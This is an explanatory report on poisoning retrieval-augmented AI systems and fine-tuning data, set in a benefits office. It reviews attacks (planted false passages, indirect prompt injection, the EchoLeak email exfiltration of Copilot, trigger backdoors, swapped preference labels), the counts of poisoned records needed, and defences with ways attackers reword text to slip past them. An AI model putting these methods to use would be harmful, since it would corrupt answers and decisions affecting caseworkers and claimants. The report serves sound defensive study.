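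The ToxicRAG percentages should be read with caution. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages out of 2.7 million and added 100 planted ones, so nearly half of the searchable passages were false. They indexed 200 genuine passages for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS-MARCO, and they warn against reading the results as performance on the full collections. Each figure comes from a single run, and the attacks may have been tested on different sets of questions.

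The paper's results also vary between tests. In the main comparison, ToxicRAG succeeded on 88% of the Natural Questions items with the Llama 3 8B model, but in a later test with apparently the same settings, it succeeded on 71%. That 17-point gap is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over its strongest rival, which was at most 11 points on any dataset. There is good evidence that one well-written passage can often mislead a small model, but the ranking of the newer attacks is much less certain.

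MS-MARCO is the most realistic test of the three because planted passages made up only about 1% of its index. The search returned a planted passage in 66% of cases, though not necessarily the one written for that question, and Llama 3 8B gave the target answer in 62%. This suggests that the model gave the target answer at least 94% of the time when the search returned the relevant planted passage. Most failures seem to have occurred because the search did not return that passage.

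### What raises or lowers the success rate

*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested 432 configurations of a RAG system to see which design choices affect poisoning. The study used 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, and planted passages written to share many words with the questions.

The attack succeeded most often against systems that used keyword search, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Switching to embedding search lowered the success rate by about 7 percentage points on average, and switching to a search that follows links between related documents lowered it by about 14. These differences are partly due to the attack's design, because its passages repeat the question's words and so rank high in a keyword search. An attacker who expected embedding search could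 write passages that rank high in that instead, as the medical study shows.

Many systems combine keyword and embedding search, which Pereira and colleagues didn't test. An attacker might need a planted passage to rank well in both searches, or a very high rank in one might be enough. That probably depends on how the system merges the two lists of results.

They didn't test reranking either. In reranking, a second model reads each candidate passage together with the question and reorders the candidates. It can remove passages that share words with the question but don't answer it. But a planted passage usually answers the question very directly, so a reranker that judges relevance may well move it up. Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on two more elaborate RAG designs that assess the relevance or usefulness of retrieved text. Its success rate fell from between 91% and 99% to between 73%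 and 87%, so most attacks still succeeded.

Retrieving more passages has two opposing effects. It makes retrieving a planted passage more likely. In tests by Pereira and colleagues, going from two passages to five raised that chance by about 9 percentage points. But it can also bring in more genuine passages, which can reduce the planted passage's influence. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages on HotpotQA, of which only about five were planted, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 41%. Processing that much text takes more computation, and an attacker who can plant more passages can offset some of the benefit.

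A second source can help if the attacker can't write to it. Pereira and colleagues added a clean copy of the collection to a system with a poisoned one, which lowered the attack's success rate by about 4 points on average. Poisoning the second copy as well raised the rate by about 6 points. This is a reason for an agency to keep a protected collection of statutes and current manuals alongside the shared drive. But if the protected collection copies from the drive every night, it will copy the planted passages too.

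A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to mislead. In the same tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the attacker's answer about 17 percentage points more often than Meta's Llama 4 Scout and declined to answer less often. In the original PoisonedRAG experiments, GPT-4 was misled at least as often as some much smaller models. A RAG system normally instructs the model to answer from the retrieved passages, so a model that follows instructions well is unlikely to reject a planted passage that is clear and relevant.

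Li, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG*, measured lost accuracy rather than the attacker's success. They attacked a system that used GPT-4o, without access to its search model. The share of the system's answers that exactly matched the correct answer fell from 82% to between 45% and 68% on Natural Questions, and from 92% to between 7% and 48% on PopQA, both sets of factual questions. The result depended heavily on which small model the attacker used to write the passages.

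The newest answering models in all these experiments date from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for the models that agencies were adopting in late 2026. But the mechanism doesn't depend on a weakness of old models, because even an excellent model may have no information about something like a local savings limit beyond what the retrieved passages contain.

Agents that search several times may be harder to mislead. Zou and colleagues tested an agent that wrote its own search queries, read the results and searched again if needed. The attack succeeded on 72% of Natural Questions items, 58% of HotpotQA items and 52% of MS-MARCO items, compared with 91% to 99% for the ordinary system. One likely reason is that the agent's queries differed from the question the attacker had prepared for. Repeated searching could also cause harm, because a false claim found early may shape later queries. The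 test used models from 2023 or earlier, and a current agent could behave quite differently.

### Two memos and forty memos

The effect of coverage is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a caseworker asks whether a flood-relief grant counts towards the savings limit. Only two memos in the office's index deal with this, and both say that it does. The system retrieves five passages, so before any attack it returns the two memos and three passages about other grants. The similarity scores, which are invented, might be:

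- Genuine memos: 0.82 and 0.79
- Passages about other grants: 0.55, 0.52 and 0.50

Suppose an attacker plants three passages claiming that the grant doesn't count. They score 0.75, 0.74 and 0.72. Both memos still rank higher, but the planted passages replace the three about other grants. The model receives three passages saying that the grant doesn't count and two saying that it does. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, three planted passages out of five produced the target answer 78% to 84% of the time.

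The attacker didn't have to outrank either memo, because the genuine passages competing for the last three places had low scores. In general, for a system that retrieves k passages to include all n planted ones, the lowest-scoring planted passage must outscore the genuine passage that ranks k − n + 1 among the genuine ones. Here that is the third-best genuine passage, which scored only 0.55.

Now suppose that forty memos cover the grant, perhaps because floods are common and many offices have asked about it. The five best score 0.85, 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.81. The same planted passages, with a top score of 0.75, don't reach the first five, so the model never sees them and the attack fails, even though nobody has checked for them or detected them.

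A more careful attacker could still write three passages that score 0.90. The model would then receive all three false passages and only the two highest-scoring memos, the same ratio as when the office had only two memos. The other 38 would not affect the answer. Having many accurate memos on a topic makes it harder for planted passages to be retrieved, but once they are, the additional memos help only if the system retrieves enough passages to include them.

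If the system retrieved 20 passages instead of five, the model would receive different evidence in the two cases. On the thinly covered topic, it would receive three planted passages, two memos and 15 passages about other things, while on the well-covered topic, the three planted passages would come with 17 memos that contradict them. Voting and filtering defences could also use a disagreement that large to counter the planted passages.

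A single planted passage may outweigh even 17 older memos if it presents itself as an update. If it says that the rule changed last month, it doesn't contradict the older memos. A real policy change looks the same on the day it takes effect, when there is one new memo and many old ones. A system that always followed the majority of documents would therefore give caseworkers the old policy after a real change, until enough new documents had accumulated.

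Much of an agency's knowledge is recorded in only a few documents. Common rules appear in the manual, training material and hundreds of decisions, but an unusual exemption or a small programme may appear in a single document. Planted passages and honest errors are most likely to change the model's answer on these topics. Caseworkers are also more likely to ask the model about them, since they already know the common rules.

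### Planted instructions

The attacks described so far plant false claims, so the model answers from the passages as instructed but gets the facts wrong. An attacker can also plant an instruction, such as one to ignore part of the file or to send information somewhere. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the instruction reaches the model through retrieved text instead of from the user. It works because nothing in the model's input reliably separates instructions it should follow from text it should only read.

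Planted text, whether a false claim or an instruction, has to be retrieved before it can affect the model. Once retrieved, a false claim can change what the model says about a subject, while an instruction can make it act differently. Xu and colleagues list attacks that use planted text to make a system refuse legitimate questions, and others that carry commands into workplace assistants. If the system can send email or change records, an instruction can have consequences before anyone reads an answer.

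False claims worked better than planted instructions for the narrower purpose of changing a factual answer. PoisonedRAG's false claims succeeded on 97% of the items from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. When Zou and colleagues instead planted instructions to give the target answer, they succeeded on 62%, 93% and 71%. Zou and colleagues add that earlier studies detected injected instructions with few errors. A false claim contains no command to detect, so a product that screens for prompt injection will usually miss a wrong savings limit.

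Planted instructions may also be harder to detect in an agency than in a laboratory. Government manuals contain many commands, such as "reject the application if the form is unsigned", and most of them should affect what the model tells a caseworker. A detector has to distinguish instructions meant for staff from instructions meant for the model, and an attacker can make a planted instruction look like one for staff or hide the text from human readers.

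An outsider can plant a passage without access to the organisation's systems. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used workplace assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for the model, and the employee didn't have to open it or click on anything. If a later question caused Copilot to retrieve the email, the instructions could make Copilot place confidential information in a web address, which the employee's software would contact automatically.

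EchoLeak was a demonstrated vulnerability. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and said that it knew of no affected customers. The outsider needed only to send an email, as any applicant can to a benefits office that indexes its mail. The leak was possible because the assistant could read text from strangers, read confidential files and cause data to leave the organisation. Removing any one of these permissions would have stopped the leak, even if the model had obeyed the planted instruction. No comparable restriction stops a planted false claim, because the system passes it on by answering the caseworker's question, which it has permission to do.

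## Checking retrieved passages before the model answers

A system can also check passages after the search has retrieved them and before the model reads them. The search cuts millions of passages down to a handful, so close inspection is practical. The system can't tell which passages are genuine without comparing them with something. Some defences compare the answers that different passages lead to, others compare the passages' embeddings, and one compares the figures in the passages with a separate record. Each comparison misses a different kind of planted text.

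### Voting on answers

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which gives the model only one passage, or a small group of passages, at a time. The model answers from each one separately, or outputs "I don't know", and the system combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt only the answer for its own group. This helps against planted text that dismisses the current rule as out of date, because the model never receives that text together with the genuine rule.

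The guarantee is easiest to follow when the system simply counts votes. Suppose the search returns ten passages about the savings limit. Seven support answer A ($6,000), one supports answer B ($60,000), and two don't help. A leads by six votes. An attacker then replaces r of the ten passages. The most damaging replacement removes a vote for A and adds one for B, which shrinks the lead by two:

lead after r replacements ≥ (7 − r) − (1 + r) = 6 − 2r

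After two replacements, A still wins by at least five votes to three. After three, the vote may be tied at four each, so A is no longer guaranteed to win. In general, an answer with a votes, against b for its closest rival, is safe from r replacements as long as r < (a − b)/2.

Xiang and colleagues state the condition slightly differently, counting only the genuine passages that remain and requiring the lead among them to exceed the number of planted passages. With two planted passages, the worst case leaves five genuine votes for A and one for B, so the lead is four and the condition is met. With three, the worst case leaves four genuine votes for A and one for B, so the lead is only three and the condition is not met.

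The worst case doesn't always happen. An attacker who adds passages instead of editing existing ones pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine passages. If those were the two unhelpful passages and one that supported A, six votes for A and one for B would remain, and A would still win despite the three planted passages.

The guarantee holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. Few defences can offer this, and Xiang and colleagues point out that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken defences tested only against known attacks. But the guarantee protects whatever answer the genuine passages support, which may be wrong, as when seven passages repeat last year's limit.

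Most answers are free text, and a simple count would treat "$6,000" and "a family of three may have $6,000" as different answers. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. It drops keywords whose count is below a threshold and has the model write a final answer from the remaining keywords, without the passages. If the threshold is three, two planted passages can't get "$60,000" into the final answer unless a genuine passage also produces it.

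To certify the result, the researchers work out which keywords an attacker could push above or below the threshold. They run the model on every combination of these keywords and keep the worst answer. If there are too many combinations to try, they certify nothing for that question. Another version, for longer texts, has the model read each passage alone and adds up the probabilities it gives to each next token. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, so a few planted passages have a limited effect on the total.

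On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack. The researchers could prove that it would still answer 38% of questions correctly under any attack within the assumed limit. They had no proof either way for the other questions it got right. Their evaluation concentrated on cases such as one planted passage among ten. Against known attacks, RobustRAG did better than the proof guarantees, cutting the attacks' success rates from over 90% to about 10%.

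Reading passages separately makes it harder to combine them. If the savings limit is in one passage and the exception for disabled applicants is in another, neither passage alone gives a disabled applicant's caseworker the full answer. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on HotpotQA, whose questions need information from more than one passage. Without any attack, three models answered 71% to 76% of the questions correctly in an ordinary RAG system, but only 55% to 57% with RobustRAG. RobustRAG also took about three seconds per question, compared with half a second for the ordinary system.

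Voting fails when planted passages outnumber genuine ones. In *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) tested RobustRAG with four planted passages for every genuine one, and the PoisonedRAG attack still succeeded 84% of the time on Natural Questions. Xiang and colleagues never claimed that RobustRAG could withstand this, and they note that even a person couldn't answer reliably from such passages alone. But on a topic with few genuine passages, an attacker needs only two or three planted ones to win the vote.

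### Filtering passages that are too alike

Kim and colleagues designed a defence for this situation, called RAGDefender. It uses the similarity between passages, because passages written to push the same false answer tend to resemble each other more than genuine passages do. RAGDefender first estimates the number of planted passages, N, among those retrieved. It then takes the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages (or one pair, if N is 1) and adds the square of each pair's similarity to the scores of both passages. Finally, it removes the N passages with the highest scores.

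Take the flood-relief grant again, where the search returned three planted passages and two genuine memos. A vote would go three to two for the attacker. Suppose the three planted passages have similarities of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93 with each other, and every other pair scores below 0.85. If RAGDefender correctly estimates that three passages are planted, it selects exactly these three pairs. The planted passages then score:

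- 0.95² + 0.94² ≈ 1.79
- 0.95² + 0.93² ≈ 1.77
- 0.94² + 0.93² ≈ 1.75

The memos score zero, so RAGDefender removes the planted passages and the model reads only the memos.

In tests on Natural Questions with four planted passages for every genuine one, the RAGDefender filter cut the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate against Google's Gemini from 89% to 2%. It took less than a second per question and made no extra calls to a language model. Kim and colleagues also tested it against attackers who knew how it worked. When these attackers made their planted passages less alike, the filter still cut their success rate on MS-MARCO from 97% to 15%. When they reworded the passages in other ways, they succeeded 8% to 13% of the time. The filter was much less effective in BlendedRAG, which combines several kinds of search, where attacks still succeeded 62% of the time on average.

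These tests suited RAGDefender in ways that an agency's records may not. They used at least as many planted passages as genuine ones. On Natural Questions, one genuine passage contained the answer and the other four were only loosely related, so the genuine passages had little reason to resemble each other. Government documents often repeat each other's wording. Suppose the search returns three genuine memos that all repeat the wording of one circular, and two planted passages with different wording. RAGDefender would estimate that three passages were planted and remove the three memos. This follows from its published formulas and isn't a measured result, but an agency should test for it before installing such a filter.

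RAGDefender's formula for simple factual questions also splits every set of results into two groups and treats one as planted, so it removes at least one passage even when nobody has attacked the system. If an attacker plants only one passage, there is no second planted passage for it to resemble, and RAGDefender has no particular basis for removing it.

TrustRAG, another defence from 2025, also looks for suspicious passages among the search results, but later papers describe it in different ways. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) calls it clustering-based detection. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) describes a trust score that reorders the passages, with an optional check by a language model. Quan and colleagues group it with defences that weigh the passages against what the model already knows. These descriptions may refer to parts of the same system, but papers that report results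 for "TrustRAG" may have tested different configurations.

### Filtering passages that stand out

RAGSentinel, which Quan and colleagues published in August 2026, assumes that most of the retrieved passages are genuine, which is nearly the opposite of RAGDefender's assumption. It removes the passages that don't fit with the majority.

It uses a separate, freely available model, called an encoder, to turn text into lists of numbers. The encoder first reads the question alone, which gives h₀, and then the question together with each passage i, which gives hᵢ. The difference shows how the passage shifts the encoder's internal state:

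δᵢ = hᵢ − h₀

Much of this shift reflects the topic, which all k passages share. After dropping numbers that barely respond and limiting unusually large shifts, RAGSentinel subtracts the average:

zᵢ = δᵢ − (δ₁ + … + δₖ)/k

The remainder should reflect the claims that distinguish one passage from another. RAGSentinel then finds the geometric median of these results, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Outliers affect a median less than an average. The average of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 10 is 2.8, but the median is 1. RAGSentinel scores each passage by how much its direction differs from those of the median and its nearest neighbours. It removes passages with high scores and gives the model at most half of the original set, rounded up.

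Quan and colleagues prove that this removes every planted passage if planted passages are a minority and their results lie far enough from the genuine ones. This guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's, which holds for any planted text. That distance depends on the wording of the planted passages and on the encoder, and nobody can confirm that it is large enough for a live question without knowing which passages are planted. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that not every false document will stand out in this way.

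Their tests compared the defences when one of ten passages was planted. These results are for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Accuracy is the share of correct answers without an attack, and the attack success figures are for PoisonedRAG.

| Defence | Natural Questions: accuracy / attack success | HotpotQA: accuracy / attack success | MS-MARCO: accuracy / attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
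| None | 78% / 38% | 76% / 51% | 86% / 32% |
| RobustRAG | 67% / 6% | 55% / 23% | 79% / 6% |
| TrustRAG | 81% / 9% | 71% / 19% | 89% / 8% |
| RAGSentinel | 71% / 3% | 61% / 6% | 72% / 5% |

RAGSentinel stopped the most attacks, but it lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points compared with no defence, probably because it discards at least half of the passages. With a different model, Mistral 7B, the loss was at most 5 points. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG gave ten more correct answers than RAGSentinel per hundred ordinary questions, while RAGSentinel stopped six more attacks per hundred attacked questions. Because RAGSentinel lowers accuracy on every question but helps only with attacked ones, a benefits office would get fewer wrong answers overall from TrustRAG unless a large share of its questions were under attack. Each dataset supplied only 100 questions, so small differences may be due to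 chance.

Attacks on RAGSentinel succeeded less than 14% of the time when two of ten passages were planted. With four or more planted passages, the attacker's answer could become more common than the correct one, even though four out of ten is a minority.

Quan and colleagues also tested three attacks by people who knew the whole procedure. Each attack used planted passages designed to get past one step of the procedure. On HotpotQA, the success rate rose from 8% to at most 11%. But these attackers couldn't use the encoder. In the main tests the encoder was BGE-M3, which anyone can download, so an attacker who guessed which encoder was in use could try out passages on a private copy before planting one. Quan and colleagues list attackers with access to the encoder as an open problem.

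### Combining filters

TRIS, which Bin Munir and colleagues released in September 2026, applies up to three filters to 50 retrieved passages:

- A second embedding model embeds the passages again and sorts them into three clusters. TRIS keeps the largest.
- A word comparison removes passages whose opening closely repeats the question, as simple attacks tend to do.
- A language model gives its own answer without any documents. TRIS then drops passages that strongly contradict this answer, unless they contain evidence of a legitimate update.

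The first two filters reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Most of the reduction came from the word comparison, which alone lowered the rate on Natural Questions to 4%, compared with 33% for clustering alone.

The first result is fragile. When the attackers reworded the opening of their passages, the search still returned nearly all of them, but the word comparison caught almost none. With the first two filters on, the attack succeeded 32% of the time on Natural Questions and 44% on HotpotQA. Adding the language model's check cut the Natural Questions figure to 15%, but the check took 16 to 19 seconds per question. These attackers knew only the general design of TRIS. Bin Munir and colleagues haven't tested attackers who also know its embedding model or thresholds.

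Bin Munir and colleagues report several results that count against their design, TRIS. They had expected an independent embedding model to help, because attackers write passages with the search system's model in mind. Replacing it with the search system's own model changed the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 32% to 33%. Against reworded passages, TrustRAG with its optional check did at least as well as TRIS, although that comparison used only 30 questions and each gap was only one or two questions. They withdrew their claim that TRIS does better than TrustRAG against attackers who reword passages.

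TRIS needs many retrieved passages for its clustering to work. When the search returned only five, a common setting, attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. The language model's check also works only if the model already knows the answer. On ten questions about events after its training, the model made no judgement and the check removed nothing. The other two filters still removed all the planted passages, but if an attacker had reworded them, only clustering would have been left to catch them.

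A model may not know the savings limit in a local manual. It could also remember last year's limit, so that a genuine new limit contradicts its answer. The exception for legitimate updates should then keep the new limit from being rejected, but a forged circular that cites an update could also qualify for the exception.

### One changed number

The attacks in these tests added passages written to make the model give a false answer. An insider can instead change one figure in the genuine manual. The source and the rest of the wording stay the same, and the passage ranks almost exactly where it did in the search results. If the office signs its documents, an authorised insider can also give the altered version a valid signature.

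Filters that compare embeddings have very little to detect when two passages differ only in an altered figure. Patil measured 174 such pairs and found a mean cosine similarity near 0.999. Among 100 pairs from real tax documents, the mean was 0.9996 and the lowest was 0.9974.

The reason is roughly that an embedding describes a whole passage. Many embedding models represent each of the n tokens in a passage as a list of numbers hᵢ and then average them:

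e = (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n

If only token j changed, the embedding would move by:

‖e′ − e‖ = ‖h′ⱼ − hⱼ‖ / n

In a passage of 200 tokens, the effect of the changed figure would be divided by 200.

Patil's formal proof of this blind spot assumes that changing one token leaves the representations of all the others fixed. That is false for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language and embedding models. A transformer computes each token's representation partly from the surrounding tokens, so changing one figure can change all the representations. The proof therefore doesn't rule out an embedding model whose output changes a lot when one digit changes. The measurements don't depend on the proof, but the tests on tax documents used only one small embedding model, and others might be more sensitive to such changes.

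Voting does better than embeddings here when other passages state the correct figure. If the manual now gives $60,000 and four decisions give $6,000, RobustRAG can outvote the manual. Voting can't help if only the manual gives the limit, or if the figures in the other documents were copied from it after the change.

### Checking figures against a registry

The current version of Patil's system, RAGShield, compares the figures themselves. It extracts each amount or percentage from a document and stores it in a claim registry under a key that combines the subject, attribute and unit. One key might be the standard deduction (the amount US taxpayers can subtract from their income without listing expenses) for a single filer, in dollars. The registry records the value each source gives for that key.

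In Patil's example, three sources in the registry give this deduction as $15,000. An insider changes a passage to $15,500, and the system checks the new value:

1. It finds the value with the most support. Since all three sources agree, this is $15,000.
2. It calculates the share of sources that agree with the new value, which is 0/3 = 0.
3. Its rule treats a value as suspicious if at least two sources cover the key and none agrees with it.
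4. It blocks the passage and gives the model a trusted passage with the $15,000 figure.

A change to $15,001 would fail in the same way, because the registry compares exact values. The check adds about 8 milliseconds per question.

Patil tested this on 2,742 passages from five publications of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. Software extracted 2,205 figures from them under 199 keys. Patil then made 430 altered versions by raising figures by $1, $100, $500 or $1,000, or cutting them by about 3% to imitate an old value. A check based on embeddings missed 351 of the altered versions (81.6%), while the registry missed none.

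The 79 alterations that the embedding check caught may not show that it can detect changed figures. It flagged 16 of the 86 changes of $1, 16 of the 86 changes that imitated old values, and 47 of the 258 larger increases. The rate was about 18% each time, whether the change was $1 or $1,000. The check was probably flagging certain passages whatever figure they contained, and would probably have flagged the unaltered originals too.

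### How much the RAGShield tests prove

RAGShield is a preprint by a single author, Patil, who designed both the defence and the attacks. An earlier version, which used a different method, reported that no attacks succeeded in its main tests, but that 17.5% did when insiders modified existing documents. It also claimed that an embedding-based check could catch the change from $15,000 to $15,500. That check flagged new documents whose similarity to an official document was between 0.55 and 0.92, but the current version gives the similarity of the original and altered passages in this example as 0.9997. Patil now reports that embedding checks miss most such changes. The correction is welcome, but it is also a reason to be cautious about the new perfect score.

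That score covers only figures with a second source. Patil made the 430 alterations by changing 86 keys in five ways each, choosing keys that appeared in two or more passages. The other 113 keys, 57% of the total, appeared in only one passage. Patil mentions a way to detect a conflict with a single source, but the 430 alterations didn't test it. Figures for a small programme described in a single document would fall into this untested group.

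The sources in the registry weren't very independent either. Patil filled it from the same five publications and counted different sections of one publication as separate sources. If an official enters a wrong figure in a table that feeds several publications, those publications will all contain the error. Patil's guarantee requires most sources for a figure to be correct, so with three sources it holds only if no more than one is wrong. If more than one is wrong, the registry may flag the correct figure as suspicious and approve the false one.

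The software also had to recognise what each figure referred to. At first it could do this for only 40.5% of the figures in the tax publications. Patil added patterns and had the software look for the subject in surrounding sentences, which raised the share to 99.8%. But Patil developed and tested these changes on the same publications, so the software might start much closer to 40.5% on another agency's records.

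Comparisons with other defences are even less reliable. Patil rebuilt RobustRAG and TrustRAG from their published descriptions and treated both as ways of analysing embeddings. The original RobustRAG compares answers, so although the rebuilt version missed 88% of number changes, this may be weak evidence of how the original would perform.

Patil also tested an attacker who knows that the registry exists and writes the false amount in an unusual form. Detection fell to 69.1% across 139 attempts using seven methods. Every failure happened because the software didn't recognise the amount, for instance when the passage spelled it out in words. The average overstates how well the defence works, because three of the seven methods escaped detection every time and an attacker who knew this would use one of them.

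Patil argues that such forms would also confuse the model that writes the answer, which would reduce the attack's effect. The evidence is weak, because the only test with an answering model used eight questions and TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Current models have no trouble reading amounts written in words, such as "fifteen thousand five hundred dollars".

### A lawful change in the middle of the year

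Patil tested the registry for false alarms on 100 Wikipedia passages and found none. But the passages contained no government figures, so the registry had nothing to compare. The test therefore doesn't show how the registry responds when a figure changes legitimately, which an agency needs to know.

RAGShield handles this with a calendar of expected changes. The calendar has new tax figures arriving in October or November and taking effect on 1 January, and RAGShield flags any change at another time. This works in an ordinary year, but in July 2025 Congress raised the standard deduction for single filers from $15,000 to $15,750 and applied the increase to the whole of 2025.

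Suppose an agency indexed the first guidance on the new law that month, while three sources in its registry still gave $15,000. None would agree with $15,750, so the share would be 0/3 and the registry check would flag the value as suspicious. The calendar check would flag it too, because the change came in July. Neither check can distinguish the act of Congress from the insider's change to $15,500, so RAGShield would block the correct passage and give the model one with the old amount.

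More documents would soon repeat the new figure, but that might not help quickly. If the three old sources stayed in the registry and all sources had equal weight, the new figure would need four sources to gain a majority. If the registry excluded blocked sources from the count, the new figure would never gain a majority, and a person would have to intervene.

Adding the tax year to each key would prevent some mistakes. Patil's eight-question test uses $18,000 as the correct gift tax exclusion and $19,000 as the false one, but these were the lawful amounts for 2024 and 2025. The same test uses the 2025 figure for the maximum earnings subject to Social Security tax. RAGShield does check documents for outdated tax years, which should help with annual changes. That check wouldn't have helped in July 2025, when the law changed an amount for a tax year that already had one.

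A registry entry therefore needs the figure, the legal authority for it, and the date it took effect. When a new figure conflicts with an entry, someone has to read the law to settle which is right, because counting the documents that give each figure can't settle it. The benefits office could show caseworkers both figures with a warning until the policy unit has done this. A registry is manageable for a few hundred limits and rates, but it won't cover rules that contain no number. It also protects against an insider only if the people who edit the manual can't edit the registry.

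## How altered training records change a fine-tuned model

Checks on retrieved passages can't catch bad training records, which have already changed the model's weights. These records can teach the model a false fact or a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Narrow or flawed records can also change the model's general behaviour, even if nobody intended it. The number of records needed to cause these effects depends partly on how the office turned its documents into training data.

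### From documents to training records

The simplest method is continued training on raw text, in which the model learns to predict every token in the office's manual, circulars and memos. If a memo gives the savings limit as $60,000, training makes the model more likely to produce that figure after similar wording.

A model that drafts decision letters learns from question-and-answer pairs, with the case facts as the question and the letter as the answer. Training usually computes the loss only on the letter. An attacker can leave the facts alone and change the outcome in the letter, so that the model learns to connect genuine facts with a wrong decision. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) found that including the question in the loss as well made their attack much less successful.

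The office could also collect preference pairs. Suppose supervisors see two drafts for each case and click on the better one. Each click creates a record with the case x, the preferred draft y⁺ and the rejected draft y⁻. Developers can use these records to train a reward model, which gives each draft a score r, and then train the letter-writing model to earn high scores. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, give the usual loss for one pair:

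L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

An attacker only has to swap the two labels, leaving both drafts genuine. If the reward model already scores the better draft two points higher, the loss is 0.13 for a correct pair and 2.13 for a swapped one. The resulting adjustment to the scores is proportional to 1 − σ(difference in scores), which is 0.12 for the correct pair and 0.88, about seven times as large, for the swapped one. Training generally changes a model most where its predictions are worst, so a few records that contradict what it has learned can have a disproportionate influence.

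Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model and trains the letter-writing model directly on the pairs. Swapped labels distort its training in the same way.

### Number against share

Earlier research on poisoning usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Large models would then be hard to poison, because 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The researchers were mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

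They began with pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights, and they trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text, and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

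The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team counted the attack as successful if perplexity, roughly a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack still worked when the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller.

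In a second experiment, a trigger made an existing 6.9-billion-weight model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on how many the model had seen. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made them less effective. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates to learn the behaviour.

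The fine-tuning experiments are closer to what an agency would do. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. For each poisoned example they included a harmful request with no trigger and a refusal, which helped the model learn exactly when to misbehave. Raising the size of the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate. They fitted a formula to the results, with n for the size of the set and β for the number of poisoned examples:

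attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 (3%) and about 34 in a set of 100,000 (0.034%).

GPT-3.5-turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service, showed the same pattern. In the attack meant to make the model switch to German, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed also depends on the training settings. With a training set of 1,000 examples, it rose from 20 to 90 as the team reduced the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights.

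Clean data probably helps so little because it never contains the trigger. A hundred thousand ordinary examples show the model how to behave without the trigger, so none contradicts the poisoned examples.

The models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. Souly and colleagues say they don't know whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic versions of the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

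### The same altered cases in a larger set

Suppose an insider at the benefits office wants the clients of one advice firm to have their claims granted. The insider alters some closed cases that mention the firm, so that the letters grant the claim. The office then fine-tunes a model on either 40,000 closed cases or 400,000. The Llama formula gives these estimates:

| Altered cases | Share of 40,000 | Share of 400,000 | Estimated success with 40,000 | Estimated success with 400,000 |
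|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025% | 0.0025% | 8% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.05% | 0.005% | 51% | 46% |
| 30 | 0.075% | 0.0075% | 77% | 75% |
| 50 | 0.125% | 0.0125% | 86% | 85% |

Increasing the number of altered cases from 10 to 30 helps the insider far more than adding 360,000 clean cases helps the office. An office that judged its safety by the share of altered cases would wrongly think the larger training set was ten times safer.

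These estimates are rough. Souly and colleagues tested sets of at most 100,000 examples, and their model learned to answer harmful requests, not to grant claims. The formula can't give a success rate above 86%, although one of their models with 100 poisoned examples reached 96%. Their formula for GPT-3.5-turbo is even less reliable. As printed, it gives 32 to 37 poisoned examples for 80% success, but the experiments needed 50 to 90. The team may have caused this gap by rounding one constant to a single digit. The formulas are a better guide to the small effect of clean data than to the exact number of poisoned examples needed.

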